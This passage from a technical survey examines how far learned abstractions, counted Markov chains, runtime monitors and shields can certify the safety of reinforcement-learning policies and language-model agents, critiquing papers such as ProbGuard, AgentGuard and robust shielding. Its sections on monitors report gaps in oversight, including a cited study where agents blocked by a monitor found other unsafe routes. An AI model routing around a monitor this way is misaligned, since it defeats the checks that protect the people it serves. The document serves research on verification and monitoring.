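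Part of the error may be in how long runs take, not in how often the agent survives. In the second row, the agent succeeded in 70% of runs but the observed value was only 0.010, so the successful runs must have taken more than 400 steps on average. If trips were much shorter in the latent model, it would predict a much higher value even if its survival rate was correct. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

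Doom also had the lower transition losses, which supports using the losses to compare models, though two environments are thin evidence for a ranking.

### A sound abstraction in a latent space

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) also compresses states with an autoencoder, but it claims a sound abstraction. If a region of the latent space passes the check, every real state that the encoder maps there is safe, including states no run has visited. The result also applies to the original neural controller, because the method learns how the system behaves under that controller instead of distilling a new policy.

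In exchange, they assume much more about the environment:

- It is deterministic and free of noise, and the data consist of states paired with their exact successors.
- The set of states reachable in one step from the region of interest is known. In the experiments, the system is assumed never to leave that region.
- The dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on how strongly they can vary.

The property is a yes/no one, that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe regions on the way.

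The latent model is usually nondeterministic, even if the environment is deterministic. Reed and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which the next x is x + y and the next y is 0.1x − y. Suppose the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is 1.1x, which z doesn't determine. If z = 1, the state could be (0, 1), which leads to a next sum of 0, or (1, 0), which leads to 1.1. A sound latent model therefore has to predict a set that contains every possible next code.

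Reed and colleagues predict this set by adding a hidden coordinate c for the information missing from the code. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction and its uncertainty at each point, to predict the next code from z and c. Under the smoothness assumption, this uncertainty gives a strict limit on the prediction error. The tool computes predictions for all values of c, widens them by the error limit, and adds a transition to every cell of the latent space that the widened set touches.

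The unsafe regions need similar care because a region that looks safe in the latent space may contain codes of unsafe states. The tool samples points from each unsafe region, encodes them, draws the smallest convex shape around the codes, and enlarges it by a margin that depends on the number of samples. By contrast, a code counts as "goal" only if no state outside the goal can have it. The encoder must be a convex function with further restrictions on its layers, which make these shapes behave predictably.

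Soundness then follows as it did for predicate abstraction, because every real run has a matching path through the cells. If every path from a cell succeeds, the real system therefore succeeds from every state whose code lies in that cell.

Reed and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99.99%. This figure covers only the random sampling used to map the regions into the latent space, not the possibility that the smoothness assumption is wrong.

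The method was tested on artificial systems with three and six variables, and on a robot that steers around obstacles with a neural controller. The robot's state has 26 dimensions, 24 of which are range readings from a simulated laser scanner. The encoder reduces every system to two dimensions. The figures are averages over five trials.

| System | Time to build the abstraction | Share of latent space proved to succeed |
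|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 8 min | 100% |
| 6 variables | 30 min | 100% |
| 6 variables, with an obstacle | 70 min | 47% |
| Robot, 26 variables | 104 min | 48% |

The reduction in dimension helps a great deal. On the six-variable system without the obstacle, an abstraction in the original space took 51 minutes and proved success only for states already in the goal. A grid over 26 dimensions would be impractical, since even two cells per dimension give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, cells.

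The shares measure area in the latent space, so 48% doesn't mean that the robot succeeds from 48% of its real starting states. The unproved cells also include many false alarms. When the obstacle was present, only about 40% of the runs from cells marked as certain to fail hit it, and the rest reached the goal safely. If the assumptions hold, an operator can therefore rely on a positive result from this method, but not on a negative one.

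The smoothness assumption is the weakest part of the robot result. The error limit is valid only with a known bound on the norm of the function being learned, which measures how sharply that function varies. Reed and colleagues use a class of very smooth functions and argue that one of them approximates the true dynamics extremely closely. But that function's norm can grow very large as the approximation improves, so a close approximation doesn't by itself provide the bound. They cite a method for deriving the bound from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the system's output can change with its input. The robot's dynamics have no such constant, because a laser reading jumps when the beam slips past the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and argue that a continuous model with the extra coordinate c can enclose them. The bound must then hold for that enclosing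 model, and it can't be derived from a Lipschitz constant of the real system.

The robot's controller learned in a noisy environment, but the proof covers only a noise-free one. Reed and colleagues leave open how to include noise in the latent space, so their method can't yet bound the probability that a policy fails in a stochastic environment.

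## How far can models counted from recorded runs be trusted?

The latent models of the previous section require an encoder, a transition network and a bound on their combined error. A simpler learned abstraction needs only a log of the policy's runs, not the network's weights or a model of the environment. Someone sorts the recorded states into a few groups, using hand-written labels or a clustering algorithm, and counts how often the policy moves from each group to each other group. Dividing each count by the total number of moves out of the group gives the transition probabilities of a Markov chain that a model checker can read.

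Researchers first built such graphs to explain policies to people. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Abstract Policy Graphs, in which each node stands for a set of states and each edge carries a probability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later versions that either cluster the states or group them by the predicates they satisfy.

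### Counting averages the risk

Suppose we record 1,000 runs of our robot, and the counts happen to match the true probabilities. Then 900 runs pass through n1, with 18 falls, and 100 pass through n2, with 30 falls. If both states get the label "edge", the chain's probability of a fall from "edge" is 48 in 1,000, or 0.048. The sound merged model gave 0.3 for the same grouping because it had to use the worst state in the group. The counted model uses an average over the group, which gives more weight to the states that the runs visit more often.

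The average is the right answer here, and it would be for other groupings too. Suppose every recorded run starts in the same state and continues until it reaches an unsafe state or a safe final one, and the grouping keeps these end states apart. The unbounded unsafety probability of the counted chain then equals the share of recorded runs that ended unsafe, so this probability can be found without a model checker. The two are equal because every visit to a group before the end of a run is followed by exactly one departure, so the recorded visit counts solve the same equations that the model checker would.

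The counted chain does help with questions about deadlines or about the risk from the middle of a run, but its answers depend on the Markov assumption that the next group depends only on the current group, not on how the run got there. Suppose the robot passes a green mark before n1 and a red one before n2, as in the section on recurrent networks, and the log records the marks. After a red mark, the true probability of a fall is 0.3. In the counted chain, both marks lead to "edge", and "edge" leads to a fall with probability 0.048, so the chain gives less than a sixth of the true risk, and recording more runs wouldn't correct the error.

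### Policy graphs checked with Storm

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) compares Storm's verdicts on policy graphs with a direct search for failures on three tasks. In Navigation2 and Maze, an agent moves through a continuous space to a goal and must avoid obstacles or walls. In the third task, the policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours, with a glucose reading every ten minutes, and must keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL.

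The graphs come from CAPS, a tool that clusters recorded states with a decision tree and describes each cluster in words, such as "near the start". A separately trained network, the risk critic, estimates how much discounted safety cost will follow an action. A node counts as unsafe if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold, so the label "unsafe" is learned, whereas Delgrange and colleagues need someone to supply a rule for it. Storm then checks whether the policy has at least the required probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe node.

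The direct search runs the policy from recorded states with high estimated risk. It measures how familiar a state is by how much the outputs of five further networks differ, since they differ more on states unlike the recorded ones. If a state is familiar, the search shifts it towards states where the policy's own value estimates are inconsistent, which are more likely to be poorly explored. The search reports a violation when the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

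Storm found between 5 and 11 violating paths per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. On the insulin task, DRLFuzz, an existing search method, reported the most, with 100.

The search starts from states picked for their high risk, so 94 out of 100 is not the policy's failure rate. It also ends each episode at the first violation, so 94 is close to the maximum it could report. The published algorithm counts a violation when the critic's estimate is high, not when a collision is observed, and the policy may never reach some of the shifted states. Le and colleagues consider it a strength that their insulin violations lie far from the recorded data, at an average distance of more than 49, compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. With more shifting, the distance rose to 534. But a state that far from any record could be an overlooked danger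 or a combination of readings that no patient could have.

Storm had already found violations in all three tasks, so the search didn't change any verdict until Le and colleagues added a safety shield. The shield replaces the policy's action with one from a more cautious policy whenever the critic's estimate is too high. With the shield active, Storm found no violations in Maze or Navigation2, but the search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Anyone relying on Storm alone would have accepted both shielded policies and missed any of those violations that are real.

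A violation found by Storm doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues state that it does so with certainty. A path through clusters can join pieces of different runs, like the spurious counterexamples of predicate abstraction, and the critic may be wrong in estimating that the path's last node is unsafe. Both safe and unsafe verdicts from such a graph can therefore be wrong.

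### How the clustering changes the verdict

Le and colleagues repeated the check using KMeans, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of CAPS. The two methods produced similar numbers of nodes. The table shows the share of nodes in which the graph preserved the policy's action and the number of violations Storm found.

| Task | Agreement, CAPS | Agreement, KMeans | Violations, CAPS | Violations, KMeans |
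|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | over 83% | 60% | 5 to 11 | 2 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 5 to 11 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | 5 to 11 | 0 |

With KMeans, the policies for Maze and insulin dosing would have passed. In a sound abstraction, a poor choice of cells leads to more false alarms, but here the poorer clustering removed the alarms. Averaging can cause this. If the robot's merged state N gets the average risk of its members, 0.048, it counts as safe under a threshold of 0.1, although the risk in n2 is 0.3.

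Le and colleagues blame the low agreement with the policy's actions and conclude that CAPS is faithful enough for trustworthy verification. But its agreement on the insulin task is only 37%, so the graph doesn't match the policy's actions in nearly two thirds of the nodes.

### A PAC theorem that assumes soundness

Le and colleagues also prove that if the policy has an unsafe run, Storm and the search together overlook it with probability at most δ. The proof makes three assumptions:

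- The graph over-approximates what the policy can reach, so every unsafe run either appears in it or starts in a node already marked as high-risk.
- The risk critic's error is at most a fixed amount for every state and action.
- The five networks show high uncertainty for states and actions unlike the recorded ones, except with probability δ.

The first assumption is essentially soundness, and a graph counted from a finite log gives no reason to believe it, because a transition that never occurred in the log is missing from the graph. ("Which errors does learning add, and which can be bounded?" covers how likely such gaps are.)

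In the proof, an unsafe run either appears in the graph, where Storm finds it, or lies in a region that the networks mark as unfamiliar, where the search finds it. Without the first assumption, the run could instead pass only through familiar states that the clustering has put into nodes labelled safe. Storm would then report nothing and the networks would show low uncertainty, so the theorem would no longer limit the probability of overlooking the run.

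The theorem is weak even if all three assumptions hold. A PAC theorem normally states how much data is needed to make δ small, but the δ in this theorem's conclusion is the same δ given in the third assumption, and the number of recorded runs doesn't appear. The proof also assumes that a search with a limited budget reaches every unfamiliar region that contains an unsafe run. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which the method would work, but provides no way to establish that they hold.

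### Warning an agent before it breaks a rule

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running commands or moving objects, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Its environment is often a live computer system or a household, for which nobody has an MDP, and its state includes the whole conversation so far. Operators can therefore rarely build the agent's Markov chain state by state, but they usually have logs of its runs.

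*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain counted from recorded runs to raise an alarm while the agent is running. Experts first write predicates for the domain. For an agent that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, these are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away longer than the limit". Each possible combination of true and false values is one state of the chain. In one example from the paper, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that transition is 0.168.

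In the household tests, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts haven't ruled out, so that a possible transition never gets probability zero just because it wasn't recorded. For our robot, 30 runs without a fall would give a fall probability of 1/32, or about 0.031, instead of 0. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state. At run time, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

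Some rules include a deadline, such as driving off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The predicates don't record how long the car has waited, so the chain can't predict whether the car will meet the deadline. ProbGuard therefore adds a countdown of the remaining time to the state.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, an autonomous-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They built each chain from counts over 30 simulated runs. The table gives the average warning time in seconds before a violation and the share of safe runs in which the monitor raised an alarm.

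| Rule broken | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
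| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation, but its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, came at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Each evaluation takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang and colleagues suggest running one every 0.5 to 1 second, so a warning due 0.01 seconds before a violation would come too late. The safe runs came from only six scenarios, which is little evidence that the monitor would raise no false alarms in general traffic at that threshold.

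The comparison with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's signals are to breaking a rule, also depends on the thresholds. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The two monitors can't be ranked fairly without REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting.

The driving chains come from scenarios designed to produce traffic violations, so their probabilities don't describe ordinary driving. In a left-turn stress test, the chain gives a slow car a 47% risk of collision when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and a 57% risk when a vehicle with priority is ahead. A difference like that helps developers find where the system yields badly, even if neither number holds outside the test.

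### What the warnings cost

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, again with 30 runs per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
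| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe runs but lost more than four fifths of the completed tasks. Warning it preserved most of the completed tasks and cut unsafe runs by about two thirds, though one run in seven was still unsafe. This is a substantial improvement for a monitor that needs only a few dozen runs and, once the probabilities are stored, takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

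Wang and colleagues provide a PAC analysis for their chains, but 30 runs are far fewer than it requires. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, they calculate that driving needs 185 to 1,016 runs, depending on the scenario, and that household tasks need 530 to about 100,000. They acknowledge that the guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by poorly chosen predicates, which can make the chain violate the Markov assumption.

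### Learning the model while the agent runs

ProbGuard builds its Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model continuously. Developers define the states and actions in a configuration file and add a logging call to the agent's code. Each time the agent uses a tool, a background process updates the transition probabilities of an MDP, and Storm periodically checks the MDP. If a result crosses a threshold, the system alerts a person or triggers an automatic response.

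Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Its states are stages of the work, such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. One query returns the expected number of steps until the agent finishes. A very high value suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress and should be stopped.

Another query computes Pmax, the highest probability of a successful fix over all ways of choosing actions. This forecast is optimistic because it is based on the best possible choices. After forming a hypothesis, the agent in the example searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time, but these frequencies don't affect Pmax. For an unsafe state, the same kind of query would be cautious, because it would give the probability of reaching that state under the worst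 choices in the log.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it. He also states that runtime verification can't prove anything about unobserved paths.

### Do agent runs fit a Markov chain?

The Markov assumption can be partly tested for a particular log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a tool that clusters the steps of an agent's runs, fits a Markov chain and accepts the chain only if it passes two tests.

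The first test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one. A second-order chain always fits the log at least as well, but has many more probabilities to estimate. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises this. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log-likelihoods of the two chains, which measure how well they fit, and k₁ and k₂ for their numbers of free parameters. The test computes

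ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

and accepts the ordinary chain if the result is positive, meaning that the better fit doesn't justify the extra parameters. The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs take in the log and in the chain.

The tool accepted the chain for all 30 artificial logs generated by a real Markov chain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the 15 logs generated by a second-order chain, while the AIC test rejected all of them. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about what happens within them.

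The tool also did well on runs it hadn't used for fitting. For seven artificial agent types, with 200 runs for fitting and 200 for testing, the predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. But all these logs came from simulated Markov chains with some noise added. The paper states that the result doesn't show that real agents' runs are Markov, and it leaves tests on real logs to future work.

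Passing both tests wouldn't show that a chain counted from a real log is reliable either, because the AIC test checks only one extra step of history. Suppose there is always a stretch of bare floor between the coloured mark and the edge. The last two states before a fall are then "floor" and "edge" after either colour, so a second-order chain predicts no better than an ordinary one. All successful runs also have the same length. The chain would therefore pass both tests, even though it gives a fall probability of 0.048 after a red mark and the true value is 0.3. A language-model agent can similarly act on something it read many steps earlier.

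*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the states in advance. A language model labels the steps of each run, and a learning algorithm called Alergia merges points in different runs only if what follows them looks statistically similar. With enough data, Alergia would keep "edge after green" and "edge after red" as separate states. But *ATLAS* learns each model from 20 runs. Our robot would pass a red mark in only about two of 20 runs, too few to reveal the difference in risk.

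Successive runs may also depend on each other. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) warns that failures can cluster, in which case treating the outcomes as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident.

### Good alarms, poor certificates

A counted model can still be a good alarm. An operator can measure on fresh runs how often it warns in time and how often it gives a false alarm, and can use it if those rates are acceptable, even if the model is only roughly right. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built very simple models from twelve public collections of agent runs. Each model had one state for each type of action plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43 states. Scores based on these models predicted failure well on some collections. In the best case, a randomly chosen failed run scored as riskier than a randomly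 chosen successful one 94% of the time.

Counted models are also useful for debugging. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tests computers for security flaws. In one scenario, their model showed that after finding an exploitable permission, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise took unnecessary steps first. A developer then knows which part of the logs to read and can easily check the finding there.

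The same models are poor evidence that an agent is safe. Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way to continue from its state. This removes noise and hardly affects the prediction of common failures. But if an agent deleted a database once in the recorded runs, the model would keep the state "delete database" and lose the only transition into it, so a model checker would compute a probability of 0 that the agent deletes a database. Cho and colleagues also found that a single model could replay the runs of four different language models without error on one set of tasks. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the language model does, so the list of possible transitions is little help in judging which of the four is safest.

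A monitor can also change the behaviour that the model describes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with formal safety guarantees for whole tasks. In one study it cites, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, fewer than one task in 20 ended with a correct result and no safety violation. Runs recorded before a monitor is installed can't show which routes an agent will take once the monitor blocks it, so the operator has to record new runs and count again. Even then, as with the shielded policies of Le and colleagues, Storm may find no violations when some remain.

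## Which errors does learning add, and which can be bounded?

A chain estimated by counting transitions in recorded runs can omit a transition that the real system has, or give it the wrong probability. It can also average over states that carry different risks, and become outdated when conditions change. A derived abstraction has only the last problem, if its environment model was correct to begin with. For a learned abstraction, each error needs its own bound, and each bound holds only under conditions that the data can't fully confirm.

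### A danger that never appears in the log

Our robot falls in 4.8% of runs, so the chance that 20 recorded runs contain no fall is 0.952²⁰, or about 37%. A model built by counting transitions in 20 runs without a fall has no transition to "fallen", so a model checker computes an unsafety probability of exactly 0.

Those 20 runs do support a weaker claim, that the probability of an unsafe run is at most about 0.14, with 95% confidence. If that probability were q, 20 clean runs would occur with probability (1 − q)²⁰, which drops to 0.05 when q is about 0.14. After n clean runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The limit requires only that the runs are independent and that later runs happen under the same conditions.

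Confirming the requirement of at most 0.05 this way takes 59 runs without a fall, which the robot would manage only about 5% of the time. A test that allows some falls would need more than 30,000 runs to have an even chance of confirming it, because 0.048 is so close to the limit.

The same formula applies to a controller extracted from a recurrent network. If the controller and the network agree on every decision in 149 independent runs of the network, we can be 95% confident that their probabilities of unsafe behavior differ by at most 0.02. Counting whole runs is safer than counting individual decisions because decisions within a run depend on one another.

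### How much probability is missing?

The missing mass is the total probability of everything the sample has not yet shown. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it for models built by sampling. They draw random states, simulate one step from each, and record which cell leads to which. The classic Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is c/N, where N is the number of samples and c is the number of transitions that occurred exactly once. If many transitions have occurred only once, there are probably more that haven't occurred yet. (Cho and colleagues, who drop such transitions as noise, throw away the evidence this estimate needs.)

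The estimate can be too low, so the guide adds a margin due to McAllester and Schapire. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ c/N + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/N).

In the guide's example, 12 transitions occur exactly once in 10,000 samples. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0012 + 0.0923 = 0.0935. Nearly all of this is the margin, 0.0923, which shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. Even if no transition occurred exactly once, lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 850,000 samples.

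Peper and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the model contains every transition with a probability of at least 10% under their sampling. This is true in their example, but it doesn't rule out any missing transitions, because no transition is that likely. The grid has 1,000 cells of equal size, so a random state lands in any particular cell with a probability of 0.1%, and no transition out of that cell can have a higher probability. They would need about 85 million samples to cover transitions with a probability of 0.1%.

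The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose we place our robot at random points on its platform, and the edge makes up 1% of the area. Transitions from the edge then have a total probability of at most 0.01 under this sampling. With a missing mass of 0.0935, the samples could miss all of these transitions, even though the policy passes through the edge in every run.

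Sampling from the policy's own runs solves this problem, but successive states in a run are not independent. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, show that the Good–Turing estimate can fail badly on one long run. For example, a system with 100,000 states might stay where it is with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise jump to a random state. In 10,000 steps it would visit about 100 states, so the unvisited states would hold 99.9% of the probability. The Good–Turing estimate of that share would be at most 1% on average, because the system usually stays in a state for many steps and few states occur exactly once.

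One remedy is to ignore a window of neighbouring steps when checking whether a state occurs elsewhere in the run. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the system's state to stop depending on where it started. With a suitable window, the mean squared error is roughly the mixing time divided by the length of the run, regardless of the number of states. This is an average error, so a safety claim can't use it directly as an upper limit.

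If independent runs are available, a simpler check is to build the model from some of them and replay fresh ones on it. If 300 fresh runs contain no new transition, with 95% confidence at most 1% of future runs will contain one. This 1% plays the same role as the sink probability of the language-model chains and has to be added to the computed risk in any safety claim.

### Can data show that a transition doesn't exist?

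Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a confidence interval can't prove a transition is absent, however many samples lack it. The usual solution is to assume that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability, p_min. Once the observed transitions account for more than 1 − p_min of the probability, no others can exist.

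Suppose we test going slow in n1 and assume p_min = 0.05. If 72 trials all reach the goal, the lower end of the 95% interval for the probability of reaching it exceeds 0.95, and we would conclude that a slow robot never falls there. The robot actually falls with probability 0.02, below the assumed minimum, and 72 trials without a fall occur 23% of the time. With the correct p_min of 0.02, we would need 183 trials without a fall, a run that occurs only 2.5% of the time.

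A designer may know p_min for a simulator, because the simulator's random choices are written in its code. For a real platform, assuming a value for p_min means assuming that no danger has a probability below a chosen number.

### Small errors over long runs

Even when the model includes every transition, its estimated probabilities are slightly off. Let e be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one, over all the states the policy can reach. We can see how e affects the unsafety probability by imagining the model and the real system running side by side from the same start.

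*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states the standard fact needed here. One can pair the random draws from two distributions so that they differ with a probability equal to their total variation distance. As long as the two runs are in the same state, they therefore separate at the next step with probability at most e. They stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵏ, and if they do, either both have become unsafe or neither has. So

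error in the k-step unsafety probability ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ ≤ k × e.

With e = 0.001 and k = 200 steps, k × e is 0.2 and the tighter expression gives 0.181. If the computed risk is 0.01, the true risk could therefore be 0.19. If there is no deadline, the expected length of a run in the model can replace k, because the two runs can separate only before they end.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the tighter form and use a two-state example to show that errors can grow this way. For example, if a robot patrolling a platform falls with probability 0.001 at each step and the model omits the fall, the model gives a risk of 0 over 200 steps, while the true risk is 0.181. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from training the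 model differently, because better analysis of the error can't help.

It is hard to make e small in every reachable state. If an outcome never occurs in 3,000 samples from a state, its probability is below about 0.001. But if two outcomes are equally likely, estimating their probabilities to within 0.001 takes nearly a million samples from that state alone.

### A confidence interval for every transition

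The bound k × e uses the same error for every state, including states where the error hardly matters. An interval MDP avoids this by giving each transition probability its own interval. Bacci and Parker computed such intervals from a network's weights, while here they are computed from counts.

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability reasonably compatible with the count. Above its upper end, a count this low would be very unlikely, and below its lower end, a count this high would be very unlikely. For rare events it is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. After 600 runs without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.05 on the risk, while the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.005.

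Keeping n1 and n2 separate leaves three unknown probabilities to estimate from the 1,000 runs of our robot in the previous section. If the interval for each probability has at most a 0.05/3 chance of missing the true value, all three intervals contain their true values with probability at least 95%.

| Event | Count | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering n2 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
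| Falling in n1 | 18 of 900 | 0.02 | 0.034 |
| Falling in n2 | 30 of 100 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The model checker uses the worst values in these intervals, which gives an upper limit of 0.125 × 0.42 + 0.875 × 0.034, or about 0.08. Counting the 48 falls in 1,000 runs gives an upper limit of about 0.06. The interval MDP's limit is looser because it allows for all three estimates being wrong in the most dangerous direction at once. But the interval MDP can also be used to answer questions the runs didn't test directly. For example, if the robot later enters n1 and n2 equally often, the same intervals give an upper limit of 0.5 × 0.034 + 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.23, while the true risk is 0.16.

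A larger model has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among far more intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count up to |S|² × |A| transitions for |S| states and |A| actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. Each interval may then be wrong with probability only 0.00000125. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. For a transition that never occurred in n samples, the upper limit rises from about 3.7/n with one interval to 14.3/n with 40,000, so fewer than four times as many samples are enough to bring it back down. Getting n samples in every state is harder when the policy rarely visits some states.

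### Shields for an unknown MDP

If the intervals are too wide to prove a policy safe, one can instead restrict the policy with a shield, as Le and colleagues did. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) constructs shields that keep the risk below a stated limit, but assumes the whole MDP is known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields from an interval MDP learned from samples.

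Their shield starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted violation probability. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mix of actions, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget is no more than the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest worst-case risk achievable from that state. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the violation probability within the limit, so there is no need to analyse the network.

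With a limit of 0.05 and exact probabilities, the shield would let our robot keep its policy. The shield could assign 0.02 to n1 and 0.3 to n2, for a weighted average of 0.048. With the intervals in the table, going fast in n2 gives a worst case of about 0.08, so the shield would have to forbid it. But the recorded policy never went slow in n2, so the log has no data on that action, and the interval for its probability of falling runs from 0 to 1. We therefore can't build a shield for the limit of 0.05 from these runs, even though a robot that always goes slow falls with probability only 0.02.

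Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling every action in every state from a simulator, between 10 and 20,000 times each. They tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. With small samples, the intervals for the slippery Pacman version were too wide to build a shield. Every shield they could build with intervals met the required safety level. Shields built on plain estimates without intervals often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes.

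Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation probability of up to 6.4%, so the main evidence that the interval shields are safe is the proof. The failures of the other shields are more informative, since a few violations are enough to show that a shield isn't working.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and Galesloot (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent is training instead of sampling them beforehand. They assume they know which transitions are possible, which rules out missing transitions. Using their method requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept to collect data that would make the shield less restrictive.

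### When does a certificate carry over to the real MDP?

A certificate is a function on states that proves a property through a simple check at each state. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) answers the question of whether a certificate found on a learned model is also valid for the real system, for one property, that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1.

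Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which gives each state s a number V(s) ≥ 0. Outside the target, the expected value of V at the next state must be lower than V(s) by at least a fixed amount. Since V can't fall below zero, the policy must eventually reach the target. The expected number of steps to the target is such a function, because it falls by exactly 1 per step. If the target for our robot is the end of a run, whether at the goal or in a fall, this V is 2 at the start and 1 in n1 and n2.

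Without further assumptions, no such certificate can be learned reliably from samples. Akshay and colleagues consider a state that can reach the target only through a transition with a tiny probability. Until that transition occurs, the data look the same as data from a system that is stuck forever. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 samples if its probability is one in a thousand, and about 3 million if it is one in a million. Since the probability is unknown, we can't tell from the number of states and actions how many samples are enough.

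A known p_min removes this obstacle. Let η be the sum of the model's errors over all transitions, and B the largest value of V. Switching from the learned probabilities to the real ones changes the expected next value of V by at most B × η. If V falls by at least 1 per step on the learned model, it still falls on the real system whenever

η < 1/B.

For the robot, B = 2, so any η below 0.5 is small enough. In a 100-state test model, however, one rare transition raised B to about 10,667, so η would have to be below 0.0001. The condition failed in three of the seven test models, but the certificate was valid on all seven.

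Guaranteeing success in advance takes an impractical number of samples. If D is the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target, the total error has to be below about (p_min/2)^D / (2D). With p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, this is about 0.00000003. Akshay and colleagues don't know whether the number of samples has to grow exponentially with D.

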